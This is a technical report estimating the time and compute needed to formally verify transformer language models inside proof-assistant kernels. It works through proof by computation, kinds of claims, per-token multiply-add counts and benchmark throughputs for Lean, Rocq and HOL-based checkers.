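# The cost of running transformers inside a proof assistant's kernel: from toy networks to billions of parameters

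## What it means to run a transformer inside a proof checker

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checking every step of the proofs. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. Mathematicians use them to settle whether long proofs are correct, and engineers use them to prove that compilers and other critical software meet their specifications. A neural network with fixed weights is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, so a proof assistant can in principle check theorems about it. Researchers have done this for small networks, but nobody appears to have published such a check for a transformer with billions of parameters. Transformers are the design behind current language models. This report examines how much time, memory and money the check would take, and what happens to the theorem when someone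 reduces these requirements.

Trust in a proof assistant depends on its kernel, a small program that decides whether to accept a finished proof. Bugs elsewhere in the system can't get an invalid proof accepted, because every proof still has to pass the kernel. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean for its library of formalised neural networks partly because Lean combines a practical programming language with a small trusted kernel. Everything that must be correct for a checked result to be true is called the trusted computing base. It includes the kernel, the hardware and, in practice, the wording of the theorem, since no kernel can detect that someone has proved the wrong statement.

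### Proof by computation

The kernels of Lean and Rocq can compute. Their logic contains a programming language, and the evaluation rules of that language belong to the logic: replace a function's name by its definition, put an argument in the place of a variable, pick the branch of a case distinction that applies. Kernel reduction means applying these rules to a term inside the kernel. Two terms that reduce to the same result count as equal, with no further argument. (Isabelle's kernel assembles a calculation from explicit inference steps instead. The arithmetic to be done is the same, but the cost of each step differs.)

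One method of proof that suits neural networks well is to write a function, `check`, that returns `true` or `false`, and to prove once a soundness theorem stating that the claim of interest holds whenever `check` returns `true`. For any particular case, the kernel then evaluates `check`, and if the result is `true`, the claim follows from the theorem. The written proof is one line long however much computation it requires, and the kernel does all of that computation when it checks the proof.

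A network with two inputs and one neuron is small enough to follow by hand. George and colleagues use one of this shape as their introductory example, a linear layer followed by a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. Their training targets for the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 2, −3 and −1, which the weights 2 and −3 reproduce exactly before the ReLU. With those weights, and a bias of 1 to make the sum less trivial, the network in Lean's notation is:

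```
def neuron (x y : Int) : Int := max 0 (2*x + (-3)*y + 1)
```

Suppose the claim is that the input (3, 1) gives the output 4. The function to evaluate is the equality test `neuron 3 1 == 4`, and the soundness theorem is the library fact that two integers are equal whenever this test returns `true`. Reduction runs roughly as follows:

```
neuron 3 1 == 4
max 0 (2*3 + (-3)*1 + 1) == 4      unfold the definition, insert 3 and 1
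max 0 (6 + (-3)*1 + 1) == 4        first multiplication
max 0 (6 + (-3) + 1) == 4          second multiplication
max 0 (3 + 1) == 4                 additions
max 0 4 == 4
(if 0 ≤ 4 then 4 else 0) == 4      unfold max
4 == 4                             choose the branch
true
```

The network in this example performs two multiply-adds, one of which adds the bias, and a comparison. A multiply-add is one multiplication and one addition, and is the unit of work throughout this report. The kernel does much more. Lean represents an integer either as a natural number or as the negative of a successor, so −3 is the term `negSucc 2`. To multiply −3 by 1, the kernel unfolds the definition of integer multiplication, finds which of four cases applies, multiplies the natural numbers 3 and 1, and negates the product. Overloaded symbols such as `*` and `+` add more definitions that the kernel must unfold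 before it reaches integer multiplication.

A processor does the same multiplication in a single instruction, and because of this overhead, nobody can infer how long kernel reduction will take from the speed of ordinary programs. According to lean-bench's *Compiled code is not the only way Lean evaluates*, part of the benchmarking tool's manual, Lean's interactive evaluation command can be much slower than compiled code on numerical work. `decide`, the standard command for proof by computation, is slower still because it goes through the kernel's reducer. The manual also attributes most of the time spent on kernel checking to unfolding definitions rather than to the algorithm itself.

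The kernel can also do far more arithmetic than necessary if it recomputes shared values. In a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, each output uses all 128 hidden values. If the term contains a hidden value as an unevaluated expression and reduction copies that expression into all ten outputs, the kernel may compute the first layer ten times, which takes 1,004,800 multiply-adds instead of 101,632. In a deeper network, these repetition factors multiply from layer to layer. George and colleagues avoid this duplication in the network's representation by storing it as a graph in which every intermediate value has exactly one definition and later nodes refer back to it. But their tensors are functions from an index to a number, which is convenient for proofs but can build up long chains of deferred computation, so the library includes an operation that rebuilds a tensor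 as a stored array with the same values. All the counts below assume that the kernel computes each intermediate value once, and a careless formalisation can require orders of magnitude more computation.

### Three kinds of claim

"Proving something about a network" can refer to many kinds of claims, and the work needed to prove one has little to do with the work needed to prove another. The neuron above is enough to show the difference.

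A single-input claim has the form: this input gives this output. The example just worked is one, at two multiply-adds.

A region claim is a claim that every input in a given region gives an output within given bounds. Suppose x can take any value from 2 to 4 and y any value from 0 to 1. The smallest possible value before the ReLU is 2·2 − 3·1 + 1 = 2 and the largest is 2·4 − 3·0 + 1 = 9, so the output always lies between 2 and 9. The kernel evaluates only these two sums, which take four multiply-adds in all. The soundness theorem extends the result to every input in the region, which makes it more substantial than the earlier theorem because there are infinitely many such inputs. It relies on the fact that the lower end of an input's range gives the lower end of the product when the weight is positive, and the upper end does when the weight is negative. When both factors vary, as in a transformer's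 attention step, the check has to compare up to four products to find the two ends. Carrying limits through a network layer by layer is called bound propagation. The limits tend to loosen as they pass through more layers because the calculation does not track that two intermediate values depend on the same input, so the check can return `false` for a true claim.

Testing inputs one at a time can't replace a proof, because there are too many of them. If each pixel in a 784-pixel image can stay the same or move up or down by one grey level, the image has 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, about 10³⁷⁴.

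An error-rate claim has the form "on inputs drawn from a distribution D, the model errs with probability at most ε." Suppose x and y each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, independently, and an output of zero counts as an error. Nine of the sixteen possible inputs give zero, so the error rate is 9/16, and a kernel can confirm this by evaluating the neuron sixteen times, for 32 multiply-adds. This works because the distribution is finite, small and written down. The distribution of prompts people send to a language model meets none of these conditions. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are some 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and no one has formally defined which are likely or what counts as an error on each. One can replace the distribution with a finite test set, but then the theorem covers only those test cases. One can also draw a random sample and apply a statistical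 theorem, but then the conclusion depends on how the sample was drawn, and there is some probability that the sample is unrepresentative.

For the 784-128-10 network, the corresponding claims take 101,632 multiply-adds for one image, about twice that for bounds on a region around the image, and about a billion for an exact error count on a test set of 10,000 images. The computation each claim takes for a large model depends first on how much is needed for one forward pass, which computes the network's output from one input.

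### The forward pass of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each one as a list of 768 numbers. Its forward pass starts with the embedding, which looks up the current token's row in a table and adds a second row that encodes the token's position in the text.

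The list then goes through twelve blocks of identical shape. Each block has two halves, attention and a feed-forward layer, and each half begins with normalisation. This shifts the 768 numbers to mean zero, divides them by their standard deviation and rescales them with learned factors. Many newer models skip the shift and divide by the root mean square instead. The block adds each half's output to that half's input, so information can also pass through unchanged.

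Attention is the half in which a token draws on earlier ones. Three weight matrices turn the normalised list into a query, a key and a value, and the model splits each of these into twelve heads of 64 numbers. Within a head, the model multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far. This gives one score per token, and the function softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The output of the head is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. George and colleagues define the operation for a whole sequence at once as

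Attn(Q, K, V, M) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V,

where d is the length of a query and M is a mask, which in a language model shuts out the tokens that come later. They make the mask part of the formal definition for good reason. With the wrong mask, a theorem is still a theorem, but about some other computation than the intended one. After attention a fourth matrix mixes the results of the heads.

The feed-forward half multiplies the list by a matrix that widens it from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number, and uses a second matrix to narrow the list back to 768. After the last block, the model normalises the list once more, and the output layer takes the dot product of the list with a vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The results are the scores for the next token.

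### Counting the work

Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication. In the definition that George and colleagues give, entry i of a linear layer's output is

bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ,

and each weight Wᵢⱼ occurs in it exactly once, in one multiplication followed by one addition. A matrix with a rows and b columns therefore holds ab weights and costs ab multiply-adds per token. Summed over the model, this gives the rule that a forward pass takes about one multiply-add per parameter per token.

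GPT-2 small closely fits the rule of one multiply-add per parameter per token. Each block has four attention matrices of 768 × 768 weights and two feed-forward matrices of 768 × 3,072, or 7,077,888 weights per block and 84,934,656 in all twelve blocks. The output layer adds 50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376. The sum is 123.5 million multiply-adds per token, for a model with 124.4 million parameters. The two numbers are close because GPT-2 uses the same table for the embedding, where a lookup needs no arithmetic, and for the output layer, where every entry is multiplied. Models with two separate tables need somewhat fewer multiply-adds than they have parameters.

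The rule needs two corrections. One is for mixture-of-experts models, which divide their feed-forward layers into many parallel subnetworks called experts. A small router network scores the experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The rule applies to the model's active parameters, which are the weights used to process a single token, rather than to its total parameters.

The other is that attention also multiplies activations with each other, and no weight count includes those products. With n tokens in the context, a block needs n multiply-adds for each entry of the query to compute the scores, and as many again to average the values. For L blocks whose heads have a combined width of w, that makes

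2 · L · w · n

multiply-adds on top of the weight term. In GPT-2 small this is 18,432 per token of context. At the model's full context of 1,024 tokens it reaches 18.9 million, or 15 per cent of the weight term. For models that accept very long texts it can become the larger part.

The per-token figures assume that the keys and values of all earlier tokens are already available, as they are in deployed systems, which keep them in memory. A proof about what a model does with a whole prompt must also establish these keys and values, because they are results of the same computation. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 small needs about 97 billion multiply-adds (87 billion for the blocks' weights, 9.7 billion for attention, and the output layer once, at the end), nearly 700 times as many as for the last token alone. A figure "per forward pass" can refer to either count, so it should specify which.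 The figures below are per token, and a full prompt multiplies them roughly by the number of tokens.

### Four reference models

All later estimates use four models as reference points. The smallest is the network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, a common design for recognising handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. It has no attention and needs 784 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 101,632 multiply-adds. The second is GPT-2 small. The third is a dense model (one without experts) of 8 billion parameters, with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B: 32 blocks, an internal width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its embedding and output tables are separate, so its exact count is 7.5 billion multiply-adds per token. Its attention term grows by 262,144 for every token of context and exceeds the weight term at about 28,600 tokens.

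Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, represents the frontier of models whose weights outsiders can obtain. This report uses the released model's figure of 52 billion active parameters, because that is the version an outsider can put into a theorem. The public preview that Mistral launched on 6 October 2026 had 49 billion. Mistral's documentation for the general release of 5 November (Mistral, 2026) lists 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion in total, and a vision encoder of 1.6 billion, which a claim about text alone can leave out. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) also gives 52 billion, and dates the release of the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to 29 October. The 6 per cent difference from the preview is far smaller than the other uncertainties in any estimate of this kind.

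| Model | Parameters | Multiply-adds per token, weights only | Attention, per token of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-10 digit classifier | 101,770 | 101,632 (per image) | none |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 124 million | 18,432 |
| Dense 8-billion model | 8 billion | 8 billion (exactly: 7.5 billion) | 262,144 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion, 52 billion active | 52 billion | depends on depth and head width |

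The work per input grows by a factor of about 500,000 from the digit classifier to Mistral Large 4, and long contexts add more. Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. For the last token of a text that long, a hypothetical model with 60 blocks, a combined head width of 8,192 and ordinary full attention would need close to a trillion multiply-adds for attention, about nineteen times the 52 billion for the weights. The estimates are therefore for short contexts unless otherwise noted.

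The experts complicate a proof in a way that the multiply-add count does not reflect. The model has 128 of them and uses four for each token, plus one that all tokens share, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, a German-language news report that draws on the model card. A proof about one token has to show that the router scores those four above the other 124, and can then leave out the weights of the unused experts. This saving largely disappears with longer prompts. If each token's experts were picked at random, a prompt of a hundred tokens would use about 96 per cent of them. In a region claim, the choice of experts may also vary between inputs in the region, so a proof may have to cover several sets of experts.

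### Exponentials, divisions and square roots

Adding or multiplying integers gives an integer, and the same holds for fractions, so a kernel can carry out both operations exactly. A transformer also contains a few operations for which this is not true. For one token at full context, GPT-2 small needs one exponential per head, block and context token in its softmaxes, or 12 × 12 × 1,024 = 147,456 in total, and one more for each of the 36,864 values that pass through the curved function in the feed-forward layers. It also needs 144 divisions by sums, one for each head in each block, and its normalisations require 25 square roots and as many divisions by them. Turning the final scores into probabilities would take another 50,257 exponentials, but a claim about which token scores highest can skip those because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

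The dense 8-billion-parameter model has 65 normalisations and, at a context of 8,192 tokens, about 8.8 million exponentials. It also encodes positions with sines and cosines, and it divides its attention scores by √128, which is irrational, whereas GPT-2 divides by √64, which is 8.

The exponential of any fraction other than zero is irrational, so a calculation with fractions cannot return it. Proof assistants do have real numbers, but the standard constructions define a real number through an infinite process of approximation, and a kernel cannot decide which of two such numbers is larger by reducing them. The solution is to use a rational enclosure, which is two fractions together with a proof that the true value lies between them.

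The series 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24 − … can be used to enclose e⁻¹ between two fractions. Its terms alternate in sign and shrink, so successive partial sums fall on either side of the limit, and stopping after the fourth and fifth terms gives 1/3 < e⁻¹ < 3/8. Suppose an attention head has two tokens with scores 0 and −1. The first token's share is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), which these bounds place between 8/11 (about 0.727) and 3/4 (0.75). The true value is about 0.731, and more terms narrow the gap as far as needed. Square roots are easier, because any program, trusted or not, can propose the bounds and the kernel need only square them. For example, 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more, so √2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415. George and colleagues similarly allow external libraries for rigorous numerics to produce the enclosures for the exponential and related functions.

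Enclosing the exponentials adds little computation. If we roughly assume 20 multiply-adds for each end of an enclosure, the 184,320 exponentials in GPT-2 small take 7.4 million multiply-adds, about 5 per cent of the total for that token. A more serious effect is that even a claim about a single input now requires interval arithmetic. After the first softmax, the kernel has only bounds on the activations, and it must carry those bounds through every remaining block. It can confirm that a given token has the highest score only if the lower bound on that score exceeds the upper bounds on all the others. The router in a mixture-of-experts model needs the same separation between scores. If the intervals for the fourth and fifth best experts overlap, the check cannot proceed until someone recomputes the earlier layers with more precision.

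### The number system

The estimates assume that weights and activations are integers or dyadic fractions (integers divided by a power of two). This suits quantised models, whose makers have rounded the weights to a small number of bits to save memory. Mistral released a quantised version of Large 4 together with the full one. Finite binary floating-point numbers also convert exactly, because they are all dyadic fractions.

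Sums and products of dyadic fractions are also dyadic, and a kernel can compute them exactly, but the results take more and more bits. An 8-bit weight times an 8-bit activation takes 16 bits, and a sum of 784 such products takes up to 26. Over dozens of blocks the numbers would become unmanageable, especially since attention multiplies activations with each other. Division can also give results that are not dyadic, such as 1/3. Some rounding is therefore unavoidable. It can be part of the network's definition, so that the theorem is an exact equation about an integer network, perhaps with a lookup table in place of the exponential. Or it can be part of the check, which then always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and the theorem is about the ideal network over the real numbers. George and colleagues build their library so that the same graph can run over real numbers, 32-bit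 floating point or intervals, so a single definition of the network serves for both the claim and the calculation that supports it.

Deployed models compute in floating point rather than in exact or outward-rounded arithmetic. The hardware rounds after nearly every operation, and the result depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. A theorem about exact or outward-rounded arithmetic therefore applies to the deployed program only if a further proof bounds the difference. According to George and colleagues, Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit numerical error to refute claims of robustness.

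## Speed: benchmarks of computation inside proof kernels

Dividing a count of multiply-adds by the checking method's throughput, in multiply-adds per second, gives the checking time. Kernel developers usually publish timings for whole proof libraries, or for small artificial tests that stress one part of the kernel, rather than throughputs. Each throughput below therefore combines a measured time or speed ratio with an estimate of the arithmetic involved, and most are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The methods' speeds differ by much larger factors, so these rough figures are enough to distinguish them.

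### Reduction steps in Lean

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public benchmark for programs that check Lean proofs. The round in progress in late 2026 compares 36 checkers. One is the official kernel, and most of the others are independent reimplementations in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL. All of them receive the same exported files and should accept those with valid proofs and reject those with invalid ones.

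The arena reports its main timings in virtual CPU time, which is the number of machine instructions a checker executes divided by a fixed rate of 6.0 billion per second. This makes timings comparable across different hardware, but they can differ from the time a user would wait. A 4 GHz processor reaches 6 billion instructions per second only if it completes 1.5 instructions per cycle, and a program that often waits for data from memory will run slower than that. Spreading the work over several cores can shorten the wait but does not reduce virtual CPU time.

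One test, church-numerals, isolates the most basic evaluation rule, which puts an argument in the place of a variable. Logicians call one application of this rule a beta step. A Church numeral represents a number as a function that applies another function that many times, so 3 becomes

```
fun X s z => s (s (s z))
```

With Church numerals, multiplication needs no arithmetic, because repeating "apply `s` 121 times" 120 times applies `s` 14,520 times. In the test, the checker must confirm that 120 × 121 and 121 × 120 are equal. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/church-numerals"*, reducing a product to its final form takes n(n + 1) beta steps, or 14,520 for n = 120, and the steps share no work that the checker could reuse. The checker therefore spends almost all its time on beta steps.

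The official kernel takes 51.3 ms on this test, as the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* shows. Much of that is start-up. The same program needs 31.8 ms for a file with a single trivial definition, and about 32.5 ms for simple tests whose files are as large as this one, roughly 10 kilobytes. What remains can be converted as follows:

```
time above start-up:   51.3 ms − 32.5 ms = 18.8 ms
if one side counts:    14,520 / 0.0188 s ≈ 0.77 million steps per second
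if both sides count:   29,040 / 0.0188 s ≈ 1.54 million steps per second
```

The two results differ because the checker has to compare two products, and the step count covers only one of them. The kernel therefore performs about a million beta steps per second on this test, within a factor of two. An earlier round of the arena supports this figure. In that round, the official kernel took 50 ms, and a program that only reads the input took 28 ms. The difference of 22 ms gives between 0.66 and 1.3 million steps per second.

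At the arena's fixed rate, 18.8 ms corresponds to 113 million machine instructions, or between 3,900 and 7,800 for every beta step. For each step, the kernel has to walk through the body of the function, build a new copy with the argument inserted, allocate memory for it, and check whether the resulting term has occurred before. The time per step therefore depends on the size of the terms, so the rate of a million steps per second does not hold for every proof.

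### From steps to multiply-adds

A neural network's layer consists of dot products, so the useful question is how many reduction steps a kernel needs for each element of one. A simple version in Lean, for natural numbers, is

```
def dot : List Nat → List Nat → Nat → Nat
  | w :: ws, x :: xs, acc => dot ws xs (acc + w * x)
  | _, _, acc => acc
```

For each pair of entries, the kernel must open both lists, insert the two heads and the two tails into the body, pass on the running total, multiply, and add. Lean's kernel has built-in arithmetic for natural-number literals, so the multiplication is one step even if the numbers are long. By a hand count, each pair takes about ten steps if everything is written as directly as possible.

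Ordinary Lean code needs many more steps. Lean translates a recursive definition into a more primitive form before passing it to the kernel, and this form adds steps to every recursive call. In *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), a discussion thread about the benchmark, James Hanson gives the example of natural number addition, where each level of the translated recursion builds a pair and later takes it apart. Signed weights add the unfolding and case distinctions of the one-neuron example. With these additions, a hundred steps per multiply-add is a reasonable upper estimate for code that still avoids recomputation.

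At 10 to 100 steps per multiply-add, the official kernel performs between 7,700 and about 150,000 multiply-adds per second, with a geometric mean of about 30,000. The number of steps, which varies by a factor of ten, adds far more uncertainty than the measured step rate, which varies by a factor of two. Developers can influence the number of steps because it depends mostly on how the network is formalised.

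### A matrix product, and why faster checkers barely help

Another of the arena's tests, gf3-matrix-product, is much closer to a network layer. GF(3) is the field with three elements, where arithmetic uses only 0, 1 and 2 and keeps the remainder after division by 3. The official kernel takes 1.82 s. If the test multiplies two dense n by n matrices by the schoolbook method, it needs n³ multiply-adds, but the arena's results list only time, memory and file size, not n, so we can't calculate the throughput. If n were 20, the kernel would be completing about 4,500 multiply-adds per second, and if n were 50, about 70,000. The range derived from beta steps corresponds to matrices with between 24 and 65 rows.

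The matrix product is more useful for comparing checkers. The table lists it alongside two other tests: Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and grind-ring-5, from Lean's own test suite. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/grind-ring-5"* describes the latter as a theorem with a rather large proof term that needs fast reduction.

| Checker | mathlib | grind-ring-5 | gf3-matrix-product |
|---|---|---|---|
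| official | 33.7 min | 2.18 s | 1.82 s |
| nano-lean | 32 times faster | 10 times faster | 2.2 times faster |
| gruszka | 26 times faster | 9 times faster | 33% slower |
| mathgraph | 23 times faster | 8.2 times faster | 77% slower |
| rpylean | 21 times faster | 5.7 times faster | 92% slower |
| kefir | 5.9 times faster | 4.9 times faster | 2.4 times faster |
| nanoda | 2.1 times faster | 1.6 times faster | 59% slower |

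Nano-lean checks all of mathlib in 63 seconds, but its lead over the official kernel nearly disappears on the matrix product. Gruszka, mathgraph and rpylean are all more than 20 times faster than the official kernel on mathlib but slower on the matrix product. Only four of the 36 checkers are faster than the official kernel on this test, and ten fail to complete it.

The difference comes from the two workloads. A library of mathematics contains few long calculations. Much of the work in checking it is comparing two terms that should be equal, and a well-designed checker can often confirm that they are without evaluating either. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/unroll-versus-evaluate"* tests this ability. One side of an equation turns into the other if the checker unfolds the right definition once. The checker then only has to compare numerals, which takes a number of steps proportional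 to n. Evaluating both sides instead takes a number proportional to n². With n = 1,000, the choice of what to unfold changes the number of steps by a factor on the order of a thousand.

Some of the largest ratios in the arena can only come from savings of this kind. On a test called proj-applied-struct, the official kernel takes 14.0 s and nano-lean takes little more than a millisecond, which makes it 11,318 times faster. Speeding up individual steps could not achieve this, so nano-lean must be skipping nearly all the work.

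A matrix product offers fewer such opportunities. Every entry of the result depends on a full row and a full column, and with generic numbers each product has to be computed at least once. Over GF(3), a checker could in principle cache all nine possible products, but 8-bit weights and activations have 65,536, so caching helps less. The remaining work is performing the individual operations and handling intermediate terms. In the thread that Breitner started, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, attributes its lead on mathlib mainly to simpler data structures and memory management. He adds, more tentatively, that the way it represents variables may improve caching. Nanoda's result on the matrix product shows that these advantages do not automatically carry over to arithmetic.

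A kernel with faster beta steps can still be slower at arithmetic. Mathgraph finishes the church-numerals test in about 1.3 ms, including start-up, so it performs at least 11 million beta steps per second, more than seven times the highest estimate for the official kernel. But it takes 77 per cent longer than the official kernel on the matrix product, so most of its time there must go to something other than beta steps. This is also a reason to be cautious about the conversion above, which assumes that all reduction steps take the same time.

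For a neural network, the sensible adjustment for better checkers is therefore the factor of 2.4 that kefir achieves on the matrix product, not the factor of 32 on mathlib. This raises the middle estimate to about 80,000 multiply-adds per second. The figure could improve, because the arena ranks equally correct checkers by their time on mathlib, so developers have had less reason to optimise matrix products. A kernel with a built-in operation for dot products could be far faster, but that operation would become part of the trusted computing base. Using another checker also means trusting it, at least if its verdict replaces the official kernel's. Nano-lean and kefir both accept all 150 valid proofs in the arena and reject all 97 invalid ones, which is good evidence that they are reliable but does not prove it.

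### Compiled evaluation in Lean

Lean's `native_decide` command can also run a function as machine code and accept the result as a proof step. A user in a July 2025 Zulip Chat Archive discussion explains that people prefer not to use it because it evaluates the claim with Lean's compiler instead of the kernel. A bug in the compiler could make a false statement provable.

One might expect compiled code to be thousands of times faster than kernel reduction, but the same discussion includes an example in which it isn't. The statement is an equation between two identical products of a vector with a 500 by 500 matrix of rational numbers, all of them zero. Each product needs 250,000 multiply-adds. The check took 5 seconds in one version of Lean and 30 seconds in a later one:

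```
500,000 / 5 s  = 100,000 multiply-adds per second
500,000 / 30 s ≈  17,000 multiply-adds per second
```

These figures are lower bounds on the speed of the arithmetic, because the times may include loading the library and compiling the code. They still fall within the range estimated for the kernel, probably because the example uses mathlib's general definitions, in which a matrix is a function, its rows are indexed by the elements of a finite set of rationals, and each entry is a fraction in lowest terms. These definitions suit proofs, but they do not compile to a loop over an array. The order of two definitions also affected the running time of a related example. The user who asked about it had a larger proof that took five minutes in the older version and did not finish overnight in the newer one.

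A function written for speed, with machine numbers in flat arrays, should run much faster. An ordinary compiled loop over floating-point numbers does roughly 10⁸ to 10⁹ multiply-adds per second on one processor core. A proof that uses `native_decide` could reach this speed, provided someone also proves that the fast function computes the same thing as the definition in the theorem.

### Rocq: from emulated to hardware floating point

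Rocq has more built-in support for fast evaluation than Lean. Rocq's `vm_compute` command translates a term into bytecode, a compact list of simple instructions, and runs it on a virtual machine. `native_compute` generates a program in OCaml, the language Rocq is written in, and compiles it to machine code. The compiled program runs faster than bytecode, but compilation must finish before the calculation starts, so `native_compute` saves time only in long computations. Both commands apply the logic's evaluation rules, and both have been used in large proofs by computation.

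Floating-point arithmetic has been a separate obstacle. Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux (2019) explain in *Primitive Floats in Coq* that Coq, now called Rocq, long represented floating-point numbers as pairs of integers, one for the digits and one for the exponent, so every addition took several integer operations to align the two numbers, add them and round the result. They found this emulation about three orders of magnitude slower than an equivalent OCaml program. Their modified version of Coq gives proofs access to the processor's floating-point operations, and their benchmarks show potential speedups of two orders of magnitude.

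Their main application is the Cholesky decomposition, which is close enough to the arithmetic of a neural network to be useful here. It takes a symmetric matrix A and tries to find an upper triangular matrix R with A = RᵀR. For example:

```
A = | 4  2 |      R₁₁ = √4 = 2
    | 2  5 |      R₁₂ = 2 / 2 = 1
                  R₂₂ = √(5 − 1·1) = 2
```

If the algorithm finishes without taking the square root of a negative number or dividing by zero, A is positive definite, meaning that xᵀAx > 0 for every nonzero vector x. One finite calculation therefore proves a claim about infinitely many vectors. Proofs that a polynomial is never negative can use the same method.

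Most of the work is in the sums. The entry in row i and column j of R requires i − 1 multiplications, each followed by a subtraction, which cost the same as multiply-adds. Over the whole upper triangle of an n by n matrix, this gives

(n³ − n)/6 ≈ n³/6

multiply-adds. The example above needs just one, and a 400 by 400 matrix needs 10.7 million, plus 79,800 divisions and 400 square roots. An 85 by 85 matrix takes about as many multiply-adds as one image in the digit classifier.

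Floating-point rounding would seem to ruin the argument, because RᵀR no longer equals A exactly. Bertholon and colleagues rely on a theorem, which had already been proved in Coq, that bounds the accumulated error. If the floating-point algorithm succeeds on the slightly smaller matrix A − cI, where I is the identity matrix, then A itself is positive definite in exact arithmetic. The margin c is essentially

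c ≈ (n + 1) · ε · tr(A),

where tr(A) is the sum of the diagonal entries and ε is 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers. For a 400 by 400 matrix with ones on the diagonal, c is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The proof loses almost nothing by using rounded arithmetic, and the rounding does not have to be tracked operation by operation.

A similar result for sums is more directly relevant to neural networks. If a program adds n floating-point numbers without overflow, the error is at most about (n − 1)ε times the sum of their absolute values. For 4,096 terms in 64-bit arithmetic, (n − 1)ε is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. The bound holds for any order of addition, so a proof can use it without knowing the program's order. Deployed language models mostly use shorter number formats, for which ε is much larger and the bound correspondingly weaker.

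If we assume that the compiled OCaml program performs 10⁸ to 10⁹ multiply-adds per second, a slowdown of three orders of magnitude leaves 10⁵ to 10⁶ per second for emulated floats. The 400 by 400 decomposition would then take 11 to 107 seconds. A full gain of two orders of magnitude would reduce that to 0.1 to 1.1 seconds, or 10⁷ to 10⁸ multiply-adds per second.

That last range seems realistic only for native compilation. A hardware multiplication takes about as long whichever evaluator calls it, but the virtual machine has to fetch and interpret several bytecode instructions around each one to read the matrix entries and store the result. Hardware arithmetic takes so little time that this overhead dominates. For bytecode with hardware floats, 10⁶ to 10⁷ multiply-adds per second seems more realistic. The tenfold difference between the evaluators is an assumption, and it could be smaller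 for a program that spends most of its time allocating memory, since both evaluators have to do that.

These measurements date from 2019 and cover a modified version of a system that has since changed its name and much of its code. Ratios between methods on the same machine usually stay accurate longer than absolute times, so the measurements are still a fair guide to orders of magnitude. They are less reliable for predicting how long a specific proof would take today.

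Hardware floats also add to what one has to trust. The kernel now contains a representation of machine numbers, and axioms describe how the processor's operations behave. If a processor or compiler departs from the IEEE 754 floating-point standard in some rare case, an axiom is false and a proof that uses it may be wrong. Interval calculations also need outward rounding, but Bertholon and colleagues rely only on rounding to the nearest number. A checker can compensate by moving each bound outwards to a neighbouring floating-point number, which takes an extra operation per bound.

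### Higher-order logic and Candle

Isabelle and HOL Light are proof assistants based on higher-order logic. Their kernels calculate by explicit inference steps that each take existing theorems and return a new one, so a calculation is a chain of equations. To prove 3 + 5 = 8, the system writes the numbers in binary, rewrites the last digits with a theorem about digits, carries the 1, rewrites the next digits, and joins the resulting equations. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes many such rewrites, and each one passes through the kernel and allocates new theorems.

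Isabelle's users can avoid this by generating code. As Bertholon and colleagues note, Isabelle provides several evaluators for use within proofs and can translate definitions into Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala, with libraries for fast machine words. Generated code is fast for the same reason as compiled evaluation in Lean, but it adds the code generator and the compiler to the trusted computing base.

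Candle, a version of HOL Light whose kernel has a machine-checked proof of correctness, can compute quickly without this additional trust. In 2023, Oskar Abrahamsson and Magnus Myreen added a function for computation to its kernel. The user supplies an expression and the equations that define its functions. An interpreter inside the kernel evaluates the expression, and the kernel returns a theorem stating that the expression equals the result. The expressions must belong to a small language of natural numbers and pairs, so a network's negative weights would have to be encoded.

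Normally, an interpreter like this would be another part of the kernel that might contain a bug. Abrahamsson and Myreen extended Candle's correctness proof to cover it, so it added no unproved assumption. On some calculations, they measured speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over ordinary rewriting. These are ratios to a slow method, so they don't give a rate in multiply-adds per second to compare with the other benchmarks. The result matters mainly because it shows that a kernel can gain a fast evaluator along with a proof that the evaluator is correct.

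### A separate proof for each operation

Lean and Rocq users can also build a calculation out of individual theorems. Lean's `norm_num` tactic does this for numerical statements by simplifying an expression step by step and producing a piece of proof for each step, which the kernel then checks. This is convenient for the two or three inequalities in an ordinary mathematical proof, but a neural network would need a separate piece of proof for every multiply-add.

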